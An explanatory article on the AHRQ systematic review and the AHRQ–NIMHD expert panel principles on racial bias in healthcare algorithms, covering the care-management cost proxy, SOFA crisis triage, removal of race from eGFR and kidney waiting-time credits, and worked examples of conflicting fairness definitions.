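# The AHRQ evidence review and expert panel on healthcare algorithms and racial bias

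## The request from Congress and the design of the review, 2020–2023

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), funds research into how well American health care works and which patients it reaches. In September 2020 four members of Congress asked the agency to examine clinical formulas that take a patient's race into account. AHRQ then commissioned a systematic review, which searches for all the relevant studies on a question and appraises each one. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and colleagues) reported the results in December 2023. AHRQ also convened a panel of nine experts with the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities (NIMHD), one of the National Institutes of Health. *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (Chin, Afsar-Manesh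 and colleagues), published on 15 December 2023, sets out the panel's five principles. The two publications have no authors in common.

### How race enters an algorithm

A healthcare algorithm is a mathematical model or data-derived rule that informs decisions about diagnosis, treatment, risk or the allocation of resources. Some are machine-learning systems that run on insurance claims, and others are scores that a doctor can add up on paper. All of them turn facts about the patient, called input variables, such as age or a blood test result, into a number or a category. A racial or ethnic disparity is a difference between groups in access to care, quality of care or health outcomes. Algorithmic bias is a narrower term for a flaw in an algorithm's construction or use that causes patients with the same needs to be treated differently by group. Disparities have many causes besides algorithms,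 so it is hard to work out how much algorithmic bias adds to them.

Some algorithms use race openly, as an input variable. The STONE score, which estimates the likelihood that a patient in severe pain has kidney stones, is higher for patients recorded as "nonblack". A doctor may therefore be less inclined to look for a stone in a Black patient with the same symptoms. The four lawmakers cited this example in their letter to AHRQ, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2020), and complained that the score's developers never explained why Black patients should have fewer stones. Developers who include race often hope to capture genetic differences, but Tipton and colleagues respond that race is a poor proxy for genetics because genetic differences are typically greater within racial groups than between them.

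Race can also enter indirectly, through a variable that tracks it. The best-known case is a commercial program with no race variable, which large health systems use to pick patients for "high-risk care management", a service that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in October 2019. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

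Each year the software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year to predict what their care would cost in the coming year. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the service, and primary care doctors were prompted to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

Cost measures the care people receive, not the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs a year than White patients, so a model that predicts cost accurately will rank Black patients below equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons for the gap, including barriers such as transport and work, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' conduct.

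This can be put in symbols. Let R be the risk score, C the next year's cost and H the number of active chronic conditions. An algorithm is calibrated across groups for an outcome if patients with the same score have, on average, the same outcome whichever group they belong to. On cost the software passed, at least roughly:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. On health it failed:

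E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to see how much this mattered. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the swap relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which is information no algorithm has in advance. The researchers also trained new models, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of risk when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. This near doubling was a large effect, but well short of the simulated one.

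Doctors did little to undo the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health with cost. By their measure, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

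### The letter and the public request for information

In 2020, members of Congress were mainly concerned with clinical algorithms that explicitly use race. On 3 September, Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee began one inquiry by writing to the professional societies that create clinical algorithms. On 22 September, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Barbara Lee sent a letter to AHRQ. The request in this letter came from these four Democrats and Congress never voted on it, though AHRQ and its reviewers later described it as a request "from Congress".

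The lawmakers took several of their examples from a 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones on "race correction" in medicine. Besides the STONE score and the race adjustment in kidney-function estimates, the lawmakers named spirometers, lung-function devices whose manufacturers build in a correction for patients recorded as nonwhite. They also named a calculator that predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean section can safely attempt a vaginal birth. The calculator gave Black and Latina women lower odds of success, but left out marital status and type of insurance, which the underlying study had found also mattered.

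Seven questions closed the letter. The lawmakers wanted to know:

- how widely doctors use race-based algorithms and medical schools teach them;
- whether sound studies support them;
- whether the racial categories make sense, what happens to multiracial patients and whether patients can opt out;
- which other predictive factors developers had left out, and why;
- whether the algorithms harm patients of color, and by how much;
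- what happened to patients at hospitals that had dropped race;
- how standards and teaching should change.

All seven concern algorithms that have race among their inputs. The care-management software would have fallen outside the request as written.

AHRQ agreed to the review and widened its scope. The lawmakers announced the agreement on 24 February 2021 in the Office of Senator Warren's *At Warren, Booker, Wyden, and Lee, Request, Federal Research Agency Will Review* (2021). In its *Request for Information on the Use of Clinical Algorithms* (2021), published in the Federal Register on 5 March, the agency said the planned review would also cover other variables that could introduce bias, "such as prior utilization", meaning how much care a patient has used in the past. The review could therefore include cases like the one Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. The agency put 11 open-ended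 questions to clinicians, developers, insurers, device makers and patients, and gave them until 4 May to answer.

AHRQ emailed the request to about 170,000 professionals and organisations and received 42 responses. Jain, Brooks and colleagues analysed them in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2023). Three members of the team, most of whom worked at AHRQ, independently coded all 485 pages line by line and then agreed on seven themes. The respondents named 18 algorithms. Some, such as the caesarean calculator and a heart-failure risk score, include race. Others do not, such as the SOFA score of organ failure and the program that Obermeyer and colleagues had examined, listed as the "Optum algorithm".

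Respondents broadly agreed that algorithms are used throughout health care and that patients rarely know about them. They split on whether to keep race as an input variable. Some wanted it removed. One professional organisation warned that surgical risk models without race could misjudge the risk for minority patients, and that some surgeons might then avoid treating them for fear that their results would look worse than expected. Another noted that some scholars think removing race is not enough, because structural bias can remain in the data. A technology company suggested building every model twice, with and without demographic variables, and comparing the two.

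These responses are useful for showing the range of arguments, but they are weak evidence of how widely each view is held. Only five came from individuals and one from a payer, and the patients with the most at stake are almost absent. Few respondents answered all 11 questions, and Jain and colleagues could not verify the answers. They concede that the sample probably favours large, technically capable organisations that read the Federal Register.

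### Two Key Questions and four Contextual Questions

AHRQ usually contracts its evidence reviews out to Evidence-based Practice Centers. This one went to the ECRI–Penn Medicine center in Philadelphia, which pairs ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, with the University of Pennsylvania's health system. An AHRQ representative checked the work against the contract, and the agency gave guidance on the review's questions but took no direct part in the literature search, the choice of studies, the analysis or the drafting.

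The center also consulted a technical expert panel, separate from the one that AHRQ and NIMHD convened. The technical panel included people from Optum, the health-records company Cerner and the HHS office for health information technology (ONC). Members of the public could comment on the draft questions. The National Patient Advocate Foundation, a patients' group, argued in its comment that algorithms can also help patients by connecting them with financial support (NPAF, 2021).

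Key Question 1 was how algorithms affect disparities in access to care, quality of care and health outcomes. Key Question 2 was what effects mitigation strategies have. A mitigation strategy is a change to an algorithm, its data or its use that is meant to reduce algorithmic bias, such as removing race from a formula or retraining a model on a more diverse population.

The reviewers posed four Contextual Questions on matters that outcome studies seldom settle. Three concerned how common race and ethnicity are as input variables, what standards exist for avoiding bias, and how aware patients, clinicians, insurers and policymakers are of the issue. The reviewers answered these through extra literature searches and conversations with experts. For the fourth, they picked six algorithms that the literature had not widely evaluated, favouring those for common, burdensome conditions with well-documented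 disparities. They then traced how developers had built and tested each one.

The letter also covered what medical schools should teach and whether patients can opt out of racial classification, but none of the six questions that resulted from this process addresses either topic.

### How the reviewers chose and graded studies

Tipton and colleagues searched four databases (Embase, Medline, PubMed and the Cochrane Library) for studies from 1 January 2011 to 7 February 2023. Their advisers thought older studies were unlikely to reflect algorithms in current use. They also searched preprint servers and the websites of agencies and professional bodies. The searches produced 11,500 unique records. After a first pass through the titles, two analysts independently screened each abstract and then each full article, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team read 336 articles in full and kept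 58 studies: 14 for Key Question 1, 41 for Key Question 2 and three for both.

To be included for Key Question 1, a study had to involve US patients, report outcomes for at least two racial or ethnic groups, and test the algorithm on people whose data had not been used to develop it. For Key Question 2, studies could come from any country and could report results for only one group. Neither question required statistically significant results or adjustment for other differences between groups that might explain an outcome (confounders).

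The reviewers then rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its methods could have distorted its result, not racial bias. They first tried PROBAST, a checklist for prediction models, but dropped it because it deals with how developers build a model rather than what happens to patients. They then chose ROBINS-I, a tool for studies that do not assign treatments at random, which covers seven areas, including confounding, missing data and participant selection. They rated a study high-risk overall if any area was high-risk, and low-risk only if all seven were low-risk.

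Tipton and colleagues report that the team added four questions about equity on its advisers' recommendation. The questions were whether the researchers gave a clear reason for including or removing race, collected race data in consistent categories with adequate options, had enough outcomes in each group to judge the model there, and measured the model's performance properly by group. The questions about outcome counts and model performance seldom or never applied under Key Question 1, where every study tested the clinical effects of an established algorithm. The additions were sensible, but they changed only one overall rating across all 58 studies.

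### What the design could and could not detect

The review could detect benefit as well as harm, including harm from algorithms that contain no race variable, but it was much less suited to showing cause. A study could qualify under Key Question 1 by reporting how different groups fared under one algorithm, without comparing that algorithm to anything else. Such a study can show a gap between groups, but not whether the gap would have been smaller without the algorithm. Under Key Question 2, a study of a single group can show that a change helped that group, but not whether it narrowed the gap with other groups.

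The reviewers excluded studies that reported only a model's accuracy, so the review left out an algorithm that predicted less accurately for one group unless someone had also studied the effect on care. The reviewers could also find only published research, and many algorithms belong to health-record software vendors, insurers and health systems that do not disclose the details. The six case studies gave only a limited view of these algorithms.

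The larger weakness was in the studies themselves. Researchers managed patients with an algorithm or reported what happened to them in only seven of the 58 studies. The others estimated what would happen, often by running an algorithm over existing records, so their results depend on whether clinicians would use the algorithm as the researchers assumed. The studies also varied too much in condition, setting and method to combine, so Tipton and colleagues summarised them in words, and the review gives no overall figure for how much algorithms widen or narrow disparities.

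The review's findings are those of its authors, and a notice at the front says that no statement in it should be taken as an official position of AHRQ or HHS. The journal version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 12 March 2024, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. It has a different count of studies, 63 according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy.

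## What the evidence review found, 2023–2024

The 17 studies of algorithms' effects covered 18 algorithms, only four of which used race or ethnicity as an input. Tipton and colleagues concluded that algorithms reduced disparities, or would have, in five of the studies, perpetuated or worsened them in eleven, and had no effect in one. Of the eleven, four examined scores for rationing intensive care in a crisis, three examined criteria for lung cancer screening, and two examined how emergency departments rank patients by urgency. The other two examined a program that searches medical notes for signs of opioid misuse and the care-management software that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied.

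This tally is a poor guide to how often algorithms cause harm, because the researchers measured very different things. Boley and colleagues (2022) studied a Minnesota hospital where nurses rank patients on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (needs immediate care) to 5 (minor). Staff placed 59.8% of Black patients and 67% of White patients in the high-acuity group, and the reviewers counted this as a worsened disparity. But the Black patients waited about three and a half minutes less for a room. The study's main outcome was also where staff sent patients, not how their health turned out.

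Snavely and colleagues (2021) followed patients for longer. They studied the HEART Pathway, a set of rules for deciding which people with chest pain need heart tests, in three North Carolina emergency departments. Before the pathway was introduced, doctors discharged 40% of non-White and 36% of White patients early, without those tests. Afterwards they discharged 49% and 39%, so the gap widened. But over the next 30 days, deaths and heart attacks among low-risk patients did not differ significantly between the groups, and the review classed the result as "no effect", the only one it classed that way. If the study had measured only who got tested, this might have looked like another unfavourable result.

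### A harmful score without a race variable

The clearest new example of harm involves the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score of how badly a patient's organs are failing. Its designers did not intend it to predict death, but many hospitals use it that way. When there are too few ventilators or intensive care beds, some crisis plans use the score to give priority to the patients most likely to survive. If it overestimates one group's risk of dying, patients in that group get lower priority than they should.

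Miller and colleagues (2021) tested this on the records of 111,885 intensive care stays by Black and White patients. One widely used plan gives top priority to patients with scores below 6. Within that tier, Black patients had 35% lower odds of dying in hospital than White patients, so they had to be at lower risk of death to qualify. The researchers calculated that the plan would wrongly place 15.6% of Black patients in a lower tier. Two plans with broader top tiers would misplace 9.0% and 6.5%. Raising the cut-off by two points for Black patients would have equalized the odds of death.

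These are estimates of what rationing would have done. Six Boston-area hospitals scored their ventilated patients in April and May 2020, but the feared shortage never came. Riviello and colleagues (2022) estimated how many survivors would have gone without a ventilator under the strictest cut-off, and assumed that all of them would have died. The figure was 43.9% of Black patients and 28.6% of all other patients. With only 244 patients, 41 of them Black, that difference was of borderline statistical significance, and Black and White patients did not differ significantly at any cut-off.

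### Algorithms that include race

Three of the four studies of algorithms with race as an input found actual or potential reductions in disparities. Tipton and colleagues say this is because developers had included race to counter a known disparity and had explained why. Their main example is the revised Kidney Allocation System, which has governed the distribution of kidneys from deceased donors in the United States since 2014, though the details of that system do not fit this explanation well.

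The system is designed to match the kidneys likely to last longest with the patients likely to live longest. A donor index combines ten facts about the donor, including ethnicity, into a score from 0% to 100%, with lower scores for kidneys that should last longer. A second score ranks candidates by age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. Kidneys that score below 20% go first to candidates who also score below 20%. The 2014 revision also changed how waiting time is counted, so that it now runs from the start of dialysis or from joining the list, whichever came first. Black patients stood to gain from this change because they tend to spend longer on dialysis before a doctor refers them for a transplant.

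The system therefore used the donor's race to predict how long a kidney would last, but gave Black candidates no extra priority. The expected gain in equity came from counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, a rule that does not use race. Elsewhere in the review, two research teams modelled the donor index without race and found that it predicted just as well, and that about 50 to 70 more kidneys from Black donors might become available each year. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the allocation system, revised the index's formula on 31 October 2024 (OPTN, 2025).

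The evidence that the 2014 revision helped is also indirect, because Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured how quickly dialysis patients joined the waiting list, not how many received a kidney. Among patients new to dialysis, Black patients joined at a rate 19% lower than White patients before the revision and 12% lower after it. Listing rates fell for every group, but they fell by 11% for White patients and 4% for Black patients, which explains part of the narrowing. Much of the fall was in "inactive" listings, which cannot lead to a transplant, and the share of new Black candidates with active listings rose from 71.3% to 76.3%. The reviewers rated this study at high risk of bias.

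The other two favourable studies concern calculators that help doctors decide which men need a prostate biopsy. Presti and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of a calculator from the health system Kaiser Permanente, both with race as an input. One version would have spared 61% of the Black men and 39% of the White men whose biopsies were negative, while missing 5% of high-grade cancers in Black men and 4% in White men. The other, which left out prostate size, would have missed 6% of high-grade cancers in Black men and 1% in White men. Whether the calculator helps Black patients more therefore depends on the version. None of the three favourable studies compared the same algorithm with and without race, so they cannot show that including race reduced the disparity.

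Some of the best evidence of a benefit comes from an algorithm that leaves race out. Until 2005, donated lungs went to whoever had waited longest. The Lung Allocation Score replaced waiting time with an estimate of how much a transplant would improve each patient's survival. Wille and colleagues (2013) found that after the change, the share of Black patients on the waiting list who died or became too sick for surgery within three years fell from 43.8% to 14.0%, while the share for White patients fell from 30.8% to 13.3%. The gap almost disappeared, though other improvements in care may have contributed.

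### Six mitigation strategies

Twenty-one of the 44 studies on mitigation concern the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a calculated measure of kidney function in which lower values mean worse function. Tipton and colleagues sorted the strategies in all 44 studies into six groups.

| Strategy | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an input variable | 24 | Taking race out of eGFR (19 of the 24) |
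| Replacing a variable | 5 | Using other blood markers instead of race in eGFR |
| Adding a variable | 9 | Using genetic data to set doses of warfarin, a blood thinner |
| Using more representative data | 4 | Refitting a heart-disease risk score on newer, more diverse groups |
| Separate models or thresholds | 2 | A lower cut-off for Black patients in the opioid-misuse program |
| Different statistical methods | 3 | Limiting the influence of race in a model of postpartum depression |

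The counts add up to 47 because three teams tried more than one strategy. The review's detailed table has a 48th entry, a SOFA study listed under statistical methods but left out of that count. Park and colleagues (2021) tried three strategies on a single model, which predicts postpartum depression among women on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Giving more weight to key population groups during training worked best, removing race also helped, and a statistical penalty meant to limit the effect of race made no significant difference. This evidence is unusually useful because the model and the patients stayed the same.

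Adding genetic data or race to algorithms had mixed effects. In the only randomised trial among the 58 studies, Kimmel and colleagues (2013) compared warfarin dosing with and without genetic data over the first four weeks of treatment. The genetic data made no difference overall, but with it Black patients' dosing was less well controlled than White patients'. Lindley and colleagues (2022) reported that standard formulas may overestimate the dose by 30% for patients of African ancestry who carry a particular gene variant, which suggests that adding the variant might help. Adding race narrowed the gap between Black and White patients in one study of heart risk, but in another it did not improve classification for either group.

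Thompson and colleagues (2021) found that the opioid-misuse program missed 32% of Black patients who were misusing opioids, compared with 17% of White patients who were misusing them. Using a separate threshold for Black patients, lowered from 0.3 to 0.2, reduced the share missed to 25%. Tipton and colleagues concluded that no strategy is best in general, and that success depends on the algorithm, the condition, the patients and the outcome that matters.

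### Kidney function and the race multiplier

Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) dates the adjustment for Black patients to 1999 and traces it to studies with few Black participants and to a false theory that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine. One expert who commented on the draft AHRQ report noted that national survey data showed higher average creatinine in Black men and women at every age. That difference does not establish that muscle is the cause or that race is a sound way to correct for it.

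The 2009 version of the formula, from a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. A patient can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once eGFR is 20 or below. Take a patient whose result would otherwise be 18:

18 × 1.159 = 20.9

A Black patient could not start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant until the unadjusted estimate of kidney function fell to about 17.3 (the threshold of 20 divided by the race multiplier of 1.159), even when a White patient with the same age, sex and creatinine already could.

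In one national database, removing the multiplier more than doubled the proportion of Black patients who qualified for a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. At one transplant programme, Hoenig and colleagues found that 15% of the patients added to the list after the change would not have qualified before it.

A lower eGFR can also limit treatment. Doctors reduce or withhold many drugs when kidney function is low, since the drugs may build up in the body or damage the kidneys further. Casal and colleagues recalculated results for Black cancer patients and found that 5% would lose access to cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug. Diao and colleagues estimated that 38% of Black patients would receive lower doses of common medicines, and Schmeusser and colleagues found that fewer would qualify for cancer trials. These changes would correct some doses that were too high if the multiplier overstated kidney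 function, but would deprive patients of treatment they could have tolerated if the estimate without it is too low.

The method of removing race from the formula therefore matters. The simplest way is to drop the multiplier and give everyone the result that the 2009 formula gave patients who were not Black. The expert adviser objected that many of the eGFR studies had done this, which in effect discards the data on Black patients and treats the White value as the standard. The alternative, which CKD-EPI chose in 2021, is to refit the whole equation to everyone's data without a race variable. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of about 3.5 mg/dL, the 2009 formula gives 18 without the multiplier and 20.9 with it, while the 2021 formula gives about 19 whatever his race. Refitting lowers the estimate for Black patients by less than dropping the multiplier does, and slightly raises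 it for everyone else.

In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the refitted equation and wider use of cystatin C, another blood marker, to confirm results. An equation that uses both markers without race was more accurate than the old creatinine formula with race. In their published replies, Tipton and colleagues promised the adviser that they would keep revising their treatment of eGFR. The final report still puts all 19 studies under "removed race", so its summary of benefits and risks does not separate the two methods.

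### Transplants since the change

The transplant network barred formulas that include race in June 2022. From 5 January 2023, it also restored waiting time that candidates had lost because of such formulas, under a policy set out in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. According to SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients, a programme must document a past eGFR that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that test.

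The best evidence on the results is a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black, according to the medical news service HealthDay. More than 21,000 candidates were credited with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and the average wait is three to five years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the policy began and then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients with credits had received a kidney, though many would eventually have received one anyway.

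The levelling off is to be expected after a one-time correction, as Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund pointed out in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*. He added that getting onto the list remains the harder problem.

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Some had no earlier tests because doctors first found their kidney disease when their kidneys failed, and others had lost their test records. Because the remedy depends on old records, it favours patients who already had good access to care. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* identified 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre, of whom 109 received credit and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

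The network's own monitoring of the 2022 ban is consistent with Khazanchi's study. OPTN (2024) found that after two years Black recipients' share of kidney transplants had risen by 1.8 percentage points, and Black candidates' chance of a transplant within a year of listing by 3.2 points. The waiting-time credits began during the same period, so these gains may not be due to the ban alone. Deaths on the waiting list also fell, but for every group, so something other than the new formula probably contributed.

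All of these results concern transplants, so they do not show whether Black patients have since missed out on chemotherapy or received too little of other drugs.

### How strong the evidence is

Of the seven studies that went beyond simulation, three concern effects and four concern mitigation. The reviewers rated none of the 17 effect studies at low risk of bias; 12 were at moderate risk and five at high risk. Of the 44 mitigation studies, eight were at low risk of bias, 31 at moderate risk and five at high risk. The evidence of harm is also more hypothetical than the count of eleven unfavourable studies to five favourable ones suggests. Nine of the eleven are modelling exercises, and the other two are the triage studies, which could not fully separate bias from differences in how ill patients were on arrival. Two of the five favourable studies, on kidney and lung allocation, compared real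 patients before and after a change.

The *Annals of Internal Medicine* version, with its 63 studies, rests on a search extended from February to September 2023.

AHRQ opened the draft report to public comment for four weeks in early 2023, but the comments it later published, along with replies, came from five invited reviewers. One objected that AHRQ, which normally asks for strong evidence that a treatment works, was asking for equally strong evidence that algorithms already in use do harm. The reviewer noted that in environmental health, weaker evidence is enough for a warning while research continues. Tipton and colleagues replied that they had followed the scope AHRQ requested, and they added text on its limitations. The criticism is partly unfair, since most of the studies they accepted were simulations. But of the 278 articles they rejected after a full reading, 156 had an unsuitable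 design or did not report outcomes in access, quality or health, and some of those might have justified a warning.

Another reviewer called the search "extremely narrow" and listed ten papers it had missed, several from computing journals. The review team checked all ten. Six were narrative reviews or commentaries, and none had data that answered the Key Questions. This answers the objection about the ten papers, but not the reviewer's wider point that developers seldom publish their tests in medical journals.

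The reviewer who had questioned the standard of proof also called it a "strategic error" to include algorithms without a race variable, because this left less room to discuss algorithms that have one. The review team replied that it had made this choice with AHRQ. A review limited to algorithms with a race variable would have left out the SOFA scores and the care-management software, which provided much of the evidence of harm.

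## The expert panel and its five principles, 2023

The evidence review had found no mitigation strategy that works best in general. AHRQ and NIMHD still wanted advice that developers, hospitals and regulators could use, and asked their panel to recommend principles for building and using algorithms. Chin and colleagues write that testimony was particularly important to the panel's recommendations because the published literature was so limited.

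Marshall Chin, a professor of healthcare ethics at the University of Chicago, and Lucila Ohno-Machado of the Yale School of Medicine co-chaired the panel. The other seven members came from Stanford University, the American Medical Association, the Association of American Medical Colleges, the health-records company Oracle Health, the insurer Elevance Health, Prudential Financial and the company Equality AI. None of the nine worked for a patients' organisation. The paper's other 12 authors were eight HHS officials and four staff of NORC, a research organisation under contract to AHRQ. AHRQ took no part in the evidence review's analysis, but its staff helped interpret the panel's material and prepare the paper.

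The panel was not fully independent of the review. Tipton and colleagues list two panel members, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and Maia Hightower, among the technical experts who advised them on questions and methods. Hernandez-Boussard also commented on their draft. A third member, Malika Fair, was one of the "key informants" who helped shape the review's questions but took no part in its analysis.

According to AHRQ's *Guiding Principles Help Healthcare Community Address Potential Bias Resulting from Algorithms* (2023), the panel held a two-day public meeting in March 2023, where specialists in the design, use and oversight of algorithms gave their views. The panel took comments on its draft principles at a virtual meeting on 15 May. AHRQ scheduled a total of 20 minutes for three speakers to reflect "community voices", followed by 65 minutes for public comment. The panel already had a draft by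 then, although one of its principles calls for involving patients from the start.

The five principles are:

1. promote equity in health and health care in every phase of an algorithm's life;
2. make algorithms and their use transparent and explainable;
3. engage patients and communities authentically, and earn their trust;
4. identify fairness issues and trade-offs explicitly;
5. establish accountability for equity and fairness in outcomes.

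### A risk score from design to withdrawal

The panel applied its principles to a five-phase "algorithm life cycle", which it adapted from a National Academy of Medicine framework. The principles cover both machine learning and simple rules derived from data, such as giving aspirin to anyone having a heart attack.

Suppose a company builds a score that predicts which patients will fall seriously ill in the month after leaving hospital. A hospital buys the score and sends a nurse to visit every patient who scores above a cut-off.

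In the first phase, problem formulation, the company decides what to predict. Chin and colleagues want equity to be a central aim of this phase, and they ask whether an algorithm's goal is more equitable outcomes or maximum profit. If the company used future cost as a stand-in for illness, it would repeat the error that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Patients should also help decide whether an algorithm is the right answer to the problem, because some might say they need transport to a pharmacy more than a nurse.

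In the next phase, data selection, the company should publish a profile of the patients in its training data by race and ethnicity, gender, age and socioeconomic status, and let independent reviewers examine it. If a group is missing or underrepresented, the company should document the gap and, where appropriate, correct it before training the model. The panel adds a principle of "data sovereignty", under which data remain subject to the laws of the nation or state they come from. It considers this especially important for Indigenous nations.

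During development, the company trains the model and tests it separately in each group of patients. It should employ a diverse team with real influence over decisions, and disclose any bias it finds along with its attempts to fix it. Chin and colleagues also want regulators to require an information label, or model card, with enough detail for a buyer to assess the score's validity and bias, and they cite a rule that ONC had already proposed.

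At deployment, the hospital becomes responsible for much of the work. It should validate the score on the population it will affect before using it, and keep a human involved in each decision. It should tell patients that it uses the score, which of their data went into it, how it affected their care and how well it works for people in their demographic group. The panel is cautious on the lawmakers' question about opting out. It says patients should learn of "any opportunities to opt out" and receive alternatives "if appropriate", which is less than a right to refuse.

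The last phase is monitoring, which may end in the algorithm's withdrawal. The panel wants the hospital to keep an inventory of its algorithms and check them periodically, because a score can lose accuracy as patients and records change. It also wants a structured reporting system to pick up problems locally and nationally. *Proactive Algorithm Monitoring to Ensure Health Equity* (Sendak, Balu and Hernandez, 2023), the invited commentary that the journal published with the paper, focuses on monitoring.

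If the score proves unfair, someone should switch it off, and patients it has harmed should have redress. The panel models redress on patient safety, which aims to compensate people while encouraging staff to be open about mistakes. Chin and colleagues want government agencies, accreditation bodies and professional associations to mandate monitoring. But they leave large gaps in this accountability principle, because they do not say who must order a withdrawal, who would pay for redress or what a patient would have to prove.

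### Three definitions of fairness that conflict

Chin and colleagues warn that different technical definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, but they give no worked example. To illustrate with the nurse-visit score, suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients in each of groups A and B, and that 20% of group A and 10% of group B will fall seriously ill. In both groups, the score flags 80% of the patients who will fall ill (its sensitivity) and 20% of those who will stay well (its false-positive rate).

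| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will fall ill | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Patients who will stay well | 800 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 180 |
| All flagged patients | 320 (32%) | 260 (26%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 31% |

Whether this score is fair depends on the definition:

- **Demographic parity** means that the same proportion of each group receives a flag: P(flag | A) = P(flag | B). The score fails, with 32% against 26%.
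- **Equalised odds** means that both groups have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate: P(flag | ill, A) = P(flag | ill, B), and likewise for patients who stay well. The score passes.
- **Equal predictive value** means that a flag is correct equally often in both groups: P(ill | flag, A) = P(ill | flag, B). The score fails, with 50% against 31%.

A little algebra shows why a better programmer could not fix this. Let p be a group's illness rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate:

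share of patients flagged = f + p(s − f)

share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Equalised odds requires a score to flag the same share of sick patients in both groups, and the same share of healthy patients. If the groups have different rates of illness, the score must flag a larger share of one group than the other, unless it flags sick and healthy patients at the same rate. The share of flags that are correct must also differ between the groups, unless the score never flags a healthy patient. Chin and colleagues leave out these conditions, which matter in practice. If both groups fall ill at the same rate, one score can meet all three definitions.

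The hospital could force the numbers to match, but both ways of doing so have drawbacks. For demographic parity, it could lower the cut-off for group B until 320 of those patients were flagged. That would add 60 visits, but the score had missed only 20 patients in group B who would fall ill, so at least 40 of the extra visits would go to people who would have stayed well. For equal predictive value, it could make the score less accurate for group A. If the score flagged 360 healthy patients in group A instead of 160, flags would be correct 31% of the time in both groups, but no sick patient would benefit.

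The harm from a wrong flag depends on what follows it. An unnecessary nurse visit does the patient little harm, but an unnecessary operation could do a great deal. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about choosing a cut-off, which can favour either finding everyone who might benefit or sparing people needless risk.

Chin and colleagues' definition of an unbiased algorithm does not fit well with their advice on measurement. They write that an algorithm is unbiased if patients with the same "score or classification" have "the same basic needs". The nurse-visit score fails this test because a flagged patient in group A is more likely to fall ill than a flagged patient in group B. It would pass if the definition instead required patients with the same needs to have the same chance of a flag. Yet the two measures they name for checking the fairness of a model's output are demographic parity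 and equalised odds, while they list predictive value and calibration as measures of performance. A developer could therefore achieve equalised odds exactly and still build an algorithm that is biased by the paper's definition.

Whether an algorithm appears fair can depend even on whether it is judged by its scores or its classifications. Suppose that every flagged patient has a predicted risk of either 30% or 70%, and that these predictions are accurate for both groups. If 160 of the 320 flagged patients in group A and 5 of the 260 in group B have the higher score, then 160 flagged patients in group A and 80 in group B will fall ill, as in the table. Patients with the same score have the same risk in both groups, but flagged patients in group A are more likely to fall ill than flagged patients in group B.

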